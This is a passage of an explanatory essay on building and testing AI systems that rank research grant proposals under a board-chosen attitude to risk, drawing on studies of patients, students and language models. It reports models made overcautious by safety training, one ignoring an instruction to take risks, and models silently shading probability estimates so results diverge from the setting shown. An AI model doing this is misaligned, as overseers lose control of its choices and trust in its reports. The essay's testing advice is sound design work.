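Doctors don't seem to share patients' taste for long shots. Zaim, Redekop and Uyl-de Groot (2023), in *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, describe a 2017 survey by Jason Shafrin and colleagues of 84 lung cancer patients and 96 physicians. A treatment that gave 30 months of survival on average, with a few patients living much longer, appealed to 65.5% of the patients and 40.8% of the physicians. Patients would give it up only for a guaranteed 41.6 months, while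 physicians would accept a guaranteed 29 months. A physician choosing for a patient could therefore easily choose a treatment the patient wouldn't want.

*How Much Is Hope Worth?*, a commentary from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, says the earlier studies may have counted some of the benefit twice because they didn't fully separate hope from a longer life expectancy. In *Quantifying Value of Hope*, Reed, Yang and colleagues tried to separate them with a discrete choice experiment. They asked 200 current and former cancer patients to choose between treatments with different chances of living ten years, while controlling for average survival. Compared with no chance, a 5% chance was worth about $6,000 to participants and a 10% chance about $12,400, but a 20% chance had a negative value.

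The arithmetic explains the reversal. If average survival is two years, a 20% chance of living ten years accounts for almost the whole average, and the other 80% of patients live about a month. Few participants wanted that. When the average was five years, the unlucky patients still lived 3.8 years, and participants came close to risk neutrality. So people valued hope when they didn't have to give up nearly everything else for it. *Should we consider including a value for 'hope' within HTA?* judges the evidence for adding such a value to be weak, and Zaim and colleagues agree that it is not strong.

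Even strong evidence would be a weak guide to how a funder should choose between Long shot and Likely. A patient who turns down a sure 18 months is risking their own time, while a funder that turns down Likely is risking the health of people who haven't agreed to it. Very ill patients may also feel that they have little to lose. *Risk preferences over health* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2024) found that people in a representative American sample were risk-seeking when their health was poor, became risk-averse once quality of life passed 0.485, and were most cautious at full health. A funder has no health state of its own, so it isn't clear which of these attitudes it should adopt.

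The patients were also choosing between possible lengths of one person's life. Long shot and Likely both give 10 QALYs to each person they help, so a preference for uncertain survival is no reason to choose one project over the other.

That taste could matter when a funder estimates a project's benefit. Suppose two projects are equally likely to succeed. One would lead to a drug that gives every patient two more years, and the other to a drug that gives one patient in ten another 20 years and does nothing for the rest. If patients would rather have the second drug, the funder can raise its estimate of that project's benefit. It shouldn't also lower *k*, since the patients haven't said anything about funding research that will probably fail.

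### Choosing projects as a research director

*The Risk of Caution* (Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2020) studied people in a role much closer to a funder's. In the study, 191 master's students in business and finance acted as the head of a company's research division. They repeatedly ranked four invented projects, each with scores from 1 to 5 from seven reviewers. A computer then drew each project's result from a bell curve with the same average and variance as its scores, so more disagreement among reviewers meant a wider range of possible results.

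The prizes rewarded risk-taking, since the top 10% of students received $100, the top quarter received $25, and nobody lost anything for a bad result. Because only a high total could win, a student choosing between two projects with the same average should nearly always have taken the one with more spread. Instead, students chose the one with less spread 75% of the time. Those who took the most spread were three times as likely to win a prize as those who took the least.

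The experiment shows that the prizes weren't enough, but it can't show how the students would have chosen without them, because every student faced the same prizes. The students chose the project with the highest available average score 70% of the time, so they weren't choosing carelessly.

Showing the students the variance made them more cautious. At first, they were 5 percentage points less likely to choose a high-variance project than a low-variance one with the same average. The gap grew to 9 points when the screen also displayed the variance, which they could already have worked out from the scores. A designer who puts a "risk" figure beside each project may therefore push a board towards caution without meaning to. Showing the chance of a large benefit beside the chance of failure might be fairer, but the experiment didn't test that.

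In another part of the experiment, students built portfolios with budgets of $12 million to $19 million. They were about twice as reluctant to accept extra spread when the budget was small, perhaps partly because those with more money ran out of safe projects to buy.

Personal attitudes mattered too. Students who were risk-seeking in a price list about money were less put off by spread in the projects. This supports using price lists, though only 12% of the students, about 23 people, were risk-seeking. But if officials' feelings about their own money affect which research they choose, a system that learns from one official's choices will learn that person's temperament, and the agency's attitude to risk will change when the official leaves.

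The experiment is a limited guide to long shots because its projects were scored from 1 to 5, so none could offer a benefit a hundred times larger than another, and because nobody had to justify a failed grant to a minister. Still, it gives a funder good reason to ask its board what policy it wants instead of inferring the policy from the projects its staff pick.

### Combining different people's answers

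Board members will usually disagree, and the method of combining their answers can decide the result. Suppose six of ten members have a *k* of 1 and four have a *k* of 2. The six prefer Long shot and the four prefer Likely.

| Method | Long shot | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Median *k* (1) | 2,000 | 900 |
| Mean *k* (1.4) | 418 | 863 |
| Mean of the members' scores | 1,216 | 864 |

The median follows the majority and gives the other four members no influence. The result would be the same whether those four were only slightly cautious or thought every long shot was reckless. The mean of *k* reflects how strongly they feel, and here it lets the minority win, but it also rewards exaggeration. If one cautious member claimed a *k* of 10, the mean would rise to 2.2, and Long shot would fall to last place.

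Averaging the scores favours bold members because their scores are larger, so it is less of a compromise than it looks. A single member with a *k* of 0.5 scores Long shot at about 14,100, which is enough to put Long shot ahead of Likely even if the other nine members all have a *k* of 2. A funder that wants an average should therefore decide what to average before anyone sees the answers.

An average can also fail to match anyone's preferences. Reed and colleagues found four groups of patients with distinct preferences, and one of them disliked treatments more as the chance of long survival rose. ISPOR urges decision-makers to consider such differences instead of relying on the overall figure. A funder with only one grant to make can't give every group its choice, but a funder with several can divide the money. With ten grants, the six bold members could choose six projects and the four cautious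 members four, which gives the minority a share in proportion to its size.

When a panel discusses its answers, a minority with a good argument can change the majority's mind, which no formula allows. Discussion may also expose mistakes, such as accidentally treating a 2% chance as 8%. But it can also silence people. If board members give way to the most negative colleague, as reviewers on funding panels tend to, the board will end up more cautious than its members privately are. The board can guard against this by collecting private answers before and after the discussion, and by publishing the final range along with the chosen value. NICE's report on its Citizens Council similarly recorded the six members who opposed any exception for rescue.

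Before combining its members' risk attitudes, the board should check whether their disagreement affects what it would fund. A member with a *k* of 1 and a member with a *k* of 2 disagree about a single grant, but both rank a hundred independent long shots above a hundred likely projects. A large funder that asks its members about the whole budget may find that they already agree.

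## Building the attitude into the system and testing it

Suppose the board settles on a *k* of 1.1, which is mildly cautious and still puts Long shot ahead of Likely, by about 1,350 to 890. The designer now has to make the system act on that number. A formula can apply it to the chances and benefits the model has estimated, an instruction in the prompt can describe it in words, or further training can change the model until its choices fit it. The model's existing tendencies can interfere with any of these methods.

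### What models do by default

Fish and colleagues gave 54 language models questionnaires about risk, choices between lotteries, and real people's written dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. They dropped 25 models whose answers were too incompetent or inconsistent to count as preferences. They also recruited 840 people and kept 547 after checking for inattention, misunderstanding and AI-written answers. The remaining 29 models were slightly more cautious than the people and varied less.

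For each extra point a model scored on the questionnaire's seven-point scale, it was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. Its lottery choices did not predict its advice. One reason is that many models treat a choice between $10 lotteries as a maths problem and pick the one with the higher average payout. Clear differences between models appeared only when the prizes reached about $1,000.

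One of the larger lotteries, which offered a 1% chance of $10 million or a certain $30,000, resembles the choice between Long shot and Likely. Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble. Claude Opus 5 recommended the certain payment, partly because nobody can repeat such a gamble often enough for the average to matter. If every dollar counted equally, that choice would imply a *k* above 1.26, and a system with that *k* would rank Likely above Long shot. The advice may be sensible for one person's money, but it would be a poor guide for a large funder that counts QALYs.

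Across 44,196 responses, the models didn't give detectably riskier advice to people who scored higher on the risk questionnaire. The margin of error allows for an effect as large as that of the model's own score, so this is weak evidence that models don't adjust to the user. The models also received only the dilemma, not the person's score. Still, a designer shouldn't count on a model to infer the board's attitude from how the funder writes.

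Developers may be making their models more cautious by accident. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models and found that those with better safety rankings tended to be more cautious, though the rankings explained less than a tenth of the variation. To test for cause and effect, they gave five models extra training in being harmless, helpful and honest. When a model's score on these qualities rose by 10%, its appetite for risk fell by 2% to 8%.

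The largest change was in Mistral 7B, a small open model that started with few safeguards. The team offered it $10 to bet on a gamble that lost the stake 67% of the time and otherwise won two and a half times the stake, an average gain of about 15%. Its average bet fell from $5.65 before the training to $1.05 after. The training set had only 178 examples, most of them unrelated to gambling. These models are old and weak by 2026 standards, and the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones. But every major developer trains its models in a similar way, so a funder has reason to check for a similar effect.

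The same model can also treat known and unknown odds differently. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested small open models from three families. Those that reasoned before answering mostly chose the option with the higher expected value when the odds were stated. Given Ellsberg's choice between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, most of the models picked the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. One model looked neutral, but its choices followed the order in which the options appeared. A test with only stated odds would have classed several of these models as risk-neutral without showing how they might treat unknown odds. The urn test doesn't show how they might treat long shots with unknown odds either, since it involves chances near 50%.

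A model's attitude to risk can change from one task to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people steer a drone, sort emergency patients and invest money. Five of the models kept almost the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The study didn't test grant review, so a funder has to test its system on proposals.

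### A formula, an instruction or more training

With a formula, the model estimates each project's chance of success and its QALYs, and ordinary code computes *p*ᵏ × QALYs. A board member can see the 2% chance, the 100,000 QALYs and the *k* of 1.1, check the calculation by hand, and dispute each number separately. Changing *k* takes seconds, and its effect is exactly predictable. The same code can apply the funder's rule for unknown odds and any severity weight, and it can score a whole budget if someone supplies the assumptions that projects share.

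The formula's weakness is that it relies on the estimates being accurate. Ouyang and colleagues had their retrained models forecast companies' investment from transcripts of calls with shareholders. Light training sometimes improved the forecasts, but heavy training made them systematically too low. The training had therefore made the models' predictions more cautious, as well as their choices. If the same thing happens with research proposals, the formula will apply the board's caution to estimates that are already too cautious.

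The two kinds of caution multiply. Suppose the model shades every chance *p* down to *p*^1.15, which turns 2% into 1.1% and 90% into 88.6%. Few reviewers would notice. The formula then raises the shaded chance to the power 1.1, and

(*p*^1.15)^1.1 = *p*^1.265

| | Long shot | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Honest estimates, *k* = 1.1 | 1,350 | 890 |
| Shaded estimates, *k* = 1.1 | 710 | 875 |

Either amount of caution alone would leave Long shot ranked first. Together they move it to second, but the screen still shows the *k* the board chose.

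The easiest option is to add an instruction to the prompt. This suits systems that compare proposals without numbers, like the one at Stanford Impact Labs, where the designer could add a sentence such as "this funder accepts a high risk of failure in return for large benefits". Anyone can read the sentence, but they can't tell from its wording what *k* it produces.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, show how much the effect of such a sentence varies from model to model. They gave six small open models a standard questionnaire about financial risk, with prompts that encouraged boldness, caution or neither. Every model's score moved in the direction the prompts encouraged, but by very different amounts. The bold prompts raised one model's score from 27.8 to 31.2 and another's from 22.7 to 44.6. A funder that tuned its wording on one model and then used the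 same wording with another could end up with a very different attitude to risk.

Wang and colleagues put up to 40 sample choices into the prompt, all made by a decision-maker with a particular attitude, and asked the models to choose in the same way. The examples didn't help, however many were given. The models were small, and today's best ones may learn more from examples, but the result is a reason not to rely on pasting in a few of the board's past decisions.

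Training can also make a model less responsive to instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues told the fully retrained Mistral model to love risk, it still bet nothing in the $10 game. Given the same instruction, a version trained only to be harmless bet $9.00, more than the original model's $8.16, so the effect depends on the kind of training. A funder using a commercial model usually doesn't know which kind it had. Strongly worded instructions can also change a model's behavior too much. Tak and colleagues found that a small model told to act afraid almost never gambled, even when the gamble was much better on average, and that milder wording didn't reliably soften the effect.

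Further training brings a model closer to a chosen attitude. Wang and colleagues generated pairs of lotteries, used a mathematical rule to mark the better one in each pair, and trained models on the marked answers. The more successful of their two methods, direct preference optimisation, rewards a model for favouring the marked option. The trained models agreed with the rule on 85% to 98% of new pairs. The rule included some randomness, so a model that had learned it perfectly would have scored between 94% and almost 100%. With four options, agreement fell to between 71% and 94%.

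That is impressive for a model that has to learn an attitude from examples, but the formula follows the rule exactly. The training lotteries were also about money, and the models' answers to a broader questionnaire changed most on financial risks and much less on health, safety and social ones. So a funder that trained a model on bets would have little assurance about how the model would treat gene therapy proposals. Training it on the funder's past awards instead could teach it the panel's biases.

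Training is also the hardest to inspect or change. The attitude is spread across billions of numbers inside the model, and changing *k* requires another round of training. Wang and colleagues found that some models' choices didn't fit any standard rule well even before training. For one reasoning model, the best rule they found predicted 60% of its choices between two options, compared with 50% for guessing, so it makes little sense to assign a *k* to a model like that.

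If a funder has numerical estimates, the best place to set the attitude toward long shots is the formula. The prompt should ask for the chance of success and the benefit, tell the model not to lower either out of caution, and leave out *k*. Training is better used to improve the estimates, for instance by having the model forecast studies whose results are already known and correcting its errors. People should still judge proposals that nobody can put meaningful numbers on.

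### Testing the system before it ranks anything real

Even a system that uses a formula needs testing, because a language model produces the inputs and often writes the final recommendation. The funder can do most of the testing with invented proposals for which it already knows the right answers.

Testing can begin with proposals that are identical except for their stated odds and payoffs. One version always has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 QALYs. The other has a lower chance of success, and the tester raises its benefit until the system starts to prefer it. The table gives the benefit at which the system's preference should switch.

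| Chance of success | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.1 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 3,350 | 5,200 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 18,000 | 24,000 | 76,400 | 324,000 |
| 2% | 45,000 | 65,800 | 302,000 | 2,025,000 |

The tester can also work backwards from the benefit at which the system switched to the *k* it is really using:

*k* = ln(switching benefit ÷ 1,000) ÷ ln(0.9 ÷ chance of success)

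Suppose the board chose a *k* of 1.1, and the system switches at 3,350 QALYs for a 30% chance but at 302,000 for a 2% chance. The system is applying the board's *k* to ordinary projects but a *k* of 1.5 to long shots, which a test at 30% alone would have missed.

Unknown odds need a similar test. The tester gives the system two versions of a proposal, one that puts the chance of success at 0.5% to 5% and one that gives an exact figure. The exact figure starts at 2.75%, the midpoint of the range, and the tester lowers it until the system rates the two versions equally. If that happens at 1.4%, the system is subtracting 60% of half the range's width from the midpoint, since (2.75 − 1.4) ÷ 2.25 = 0.6. The funder can compare this with the penalty it chose, which may have been zero.

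The wording of a proposal should not affect the AI's recommendation if the odds and payoffs stay the same. To check this, a tester can describe the same project in two ways, as a daring attempt to overturn accepted ideas and as a careful next step from earlier findings, with a 2% chance of 100,000 QALYs in both versions. Across a hundred different projects, with the order of the two versions reversed half the time, the AI should choose each style in about half the comparisons. A result outside 40% to 60% would be unlikely to occur by chance.

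*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that those trained to reason made the same choices about risk regardless of the order of the options or whether the wording stressed gains or losses. Conversational models were sensitive to both. This favours a reasoning model for recommending research, but the study used simple gambles, and the style of a ten-page proposal could sway a model in many more ways.

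Preliminary data should have its own pair of test proposals. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe two invented researchers. One wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers, for which no dataset exists, while the other wants to study a popular English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels keep choosing the readier project, the smaller language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. Good early results can justify estimating a higher chance of success, but once the tester has stated the same chance for both versions, they should not raise the rating further. Adding a photograph and the story of a sick child to one version can test for a hidden rescue bonus in the same way.

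Then the tester should remove the stated odds and let the model estimate them. Sun and colleagues separated perception from attitude by having each participant report how dangerous a situation was before choosing what to do. A funder can likewise record the model's estimate before showing it any ranking. If the model gives the daring version a 1% chance and the careful version 3%, the wording has changed its estimate, and adjusting *k* would be the wrong fix.

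The five projects can serve as a test of the ranking under several attitudes. Leaving aside Unknown odds, which depends on a separate setting, the correct orders when the system scores one grant at a time are:

| *k* | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Below 1.21 | Long shot, Likely, Severe disease, Rescue |
| 1.21 to 1.37 | Likely, Long shot, Severe disease, Rescue |
| 1.37 to 2.04 | Likely, Severe disease, Long shot, Rescue |
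| Above 2.04 | Likely, Severe disease, Rescue, Long shot |

A system that ranks proposals in the same order with the parameter set to 1 and to 2.2 isn't using the parameter. This could easily happen without anyone noticing if a final agent reads the scores, rereads the proposals and writes its own recommendation.

A blind test can check the whole system. One member of the team secretly sets *k*, and another tries to recover it from the system's recommendations alone. If the hidden value is 1.1 and the recommendations imply 1.27, some part of the system is adding caution. To find out whether the estimates are the source, the team can ask the model for the same project's odds twice, once with the funder described as bold and once as cautious. The two answers should match, because the odds depend on biology. Even if they do, the estimates could still have a constant bias, which the team can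 detect only by testing the model's forecasts on projects with known results.

The funder should repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that models from the same family can differ sharply in their attitude to risk, and they warn that an unannounced update could disrupt a system tuned to the old version. Fish and colleagues also found that two of seven models released after their main study failed the tests of competence and consistency.

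### An AI cull in Britain

Applicants can object to an AI's role even if the system passes all these tests. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an academic network, CRANE, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a call for cybersecurity research before anyone had read them. The money came from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. After a backlash, CRANE said it would look again at every application, according to *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

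This kind of cull also applies an attitude to risk, although the dispute was about the absence of human readers. If the tool marks proposals down because they will probably fail, it removes long shots first, and the panel can't correct for this because it never sees them. Choosing *k* carefully for the remaining proposals would not bring back the ones already removed.

A first cut also makes ordinary errors more serious. Suppose a tool's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with human reviewers' scores, as the best model's did in the UK grant-scoring study. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, removing the tool's bottom half would reject about 42% of the proposals that reviewers would have put in their top half, compared with 50% if the funder drew lots. CRANE's tool may have been much better, but a funder should know how well its tool agrees with reviewers before using it to reject proposals.

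Running the tool in the background for a round, while people make all the decisions, would provide that figure. Once the tool is live, staff can read a random sample of its rejections. If it has rejected 100 proposals and 10 of them deserved further consideration, reading 20 of the 100 gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The sample should include extra proposals with low odds of success and high payoffs, because a hidden attitude to risk would do the most damage there.

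Funders do have a real problem with high application numbers and low success rates, partly because AI has made applying easier and partly because money is tight. In September 2026, UKRI announced changes to its grant assessment to speed up decisions and respond to generative AI. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, counts eight measures and traces them to a promise to cut processing times sharply by 2031.

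UKRI also plans to test AI on past applications. Nobody can lose a grant in such a trial, so it avoids CRANE's mistake. As with Stanford Impact Labs' check, the tool could agree with the original panels just because it copies their caution. The projects' results would be a better measure, but most rejected projects have none.

In the trial, researchers could partly avoid this problem by changing only the stated odds and payoff in an old application and seeing how its ranking changes. They could also check how the tool would have ranked projects that panels thought unlikely to work but that later succeeded. A handful of successes is too few to prove that the tool is well calibrated, but if it ranks nearly all of them in the bottom half, nobody should use it for initial screening.

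### When the proposals themselves change

A system can also drift while its settings stay the same, because applicants change what they send. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied proposals to NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), using confidential applications from two universities, including rejected ones, and the public summaries of all awards from 2021 to 2025. They estimated from word patterns how much of each summary a language model had written or revised, and measured how much its subject differed from work the same agency had funded the year before.

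Proposals with more AI involvement were closer to recently funded work. High rather than low involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. The team compared different proposals by the same scientist, so the drop doesn't just reflect conventional people using AI more. Style doesn't seem to explain it either, because average distinctiveness hardly changed when the team had a model rewrite summaries from 2021. This suggests that the ideas themselves had become less distinctive.

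Qian and colleagues call this an association. Scientists might use AI for routine proposals and write the unusual ones alone. The shift is also modest, and an unusual topic isn't necessarily a long shot. Still, the incentives at NIH favour more of this shift. Proposals there with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded, and those funded produced about 5% more papers, though with no detectable increase in the most cited ones. At NSF, AI involvement wasn't clearly linked to either funding success or output.

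A ranking system therefore needs more than a correct *k* to keep a portfolio bold. If fewer long shots arrive, a system that judges each one perfectly will still fund fewer of them. Testing on old applications won't reveal this problem, especially if they date from before 2023, when AI-assisted writing took off. To detect it, a funder can record the spread of estimated odds and payoffs among all applications each year, along with how far the applications are from the previous year's awards. If the pool narrows, inviting the missing kind of proposal directly would be better than lowering *k*, which would reward the riskiest of the remaining proposals whether or not they were any good.

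### What a recommendation should show

A recommendation should let the board see which part of it to argue with. For the choice between Long shot and Likely, the main figures fit in a small table:

| | Long shot | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2% | 90% |
| QALYs if it succeeds | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected QALYs | 2,000 | 900 |
| Severity or other multiplier | none | none |
| Score at the board's *k* of 1.1 | 1,350 | 890 |

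The system should give a range beside each estimate, along with the evidence for it, and mark any figure that is only a guess. It should list separately any correction for over-optimistic reviewers and any bonus for what the funder would learn. It should show the chance of a large benefit next to the chance of failure.

The board also needs to know how easily the order could change. Here Long shot stays first as long as its chance of success is above about 1.4% and *k* is below 1.21. A member who doubts the science can focus on the first threshold, and one who dislikes the gamble can focus on the second. When caution changes the order, the system should report how many expected QALYs are given up. At a *k* of 1.5, it would recommend Likely and report a loss of 1,100 expected QALYs.

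For a funder with many grants, the same page should show how the project changes the whole budget's chance of producing very little, and which other projects would fail with it. It should give the model version, and show the *k* recovered in the latest blind test beside the *k* the board chose. It should also list the proposals the system did not score and those no person has read, so the board can send them to a reviewer before it votes.
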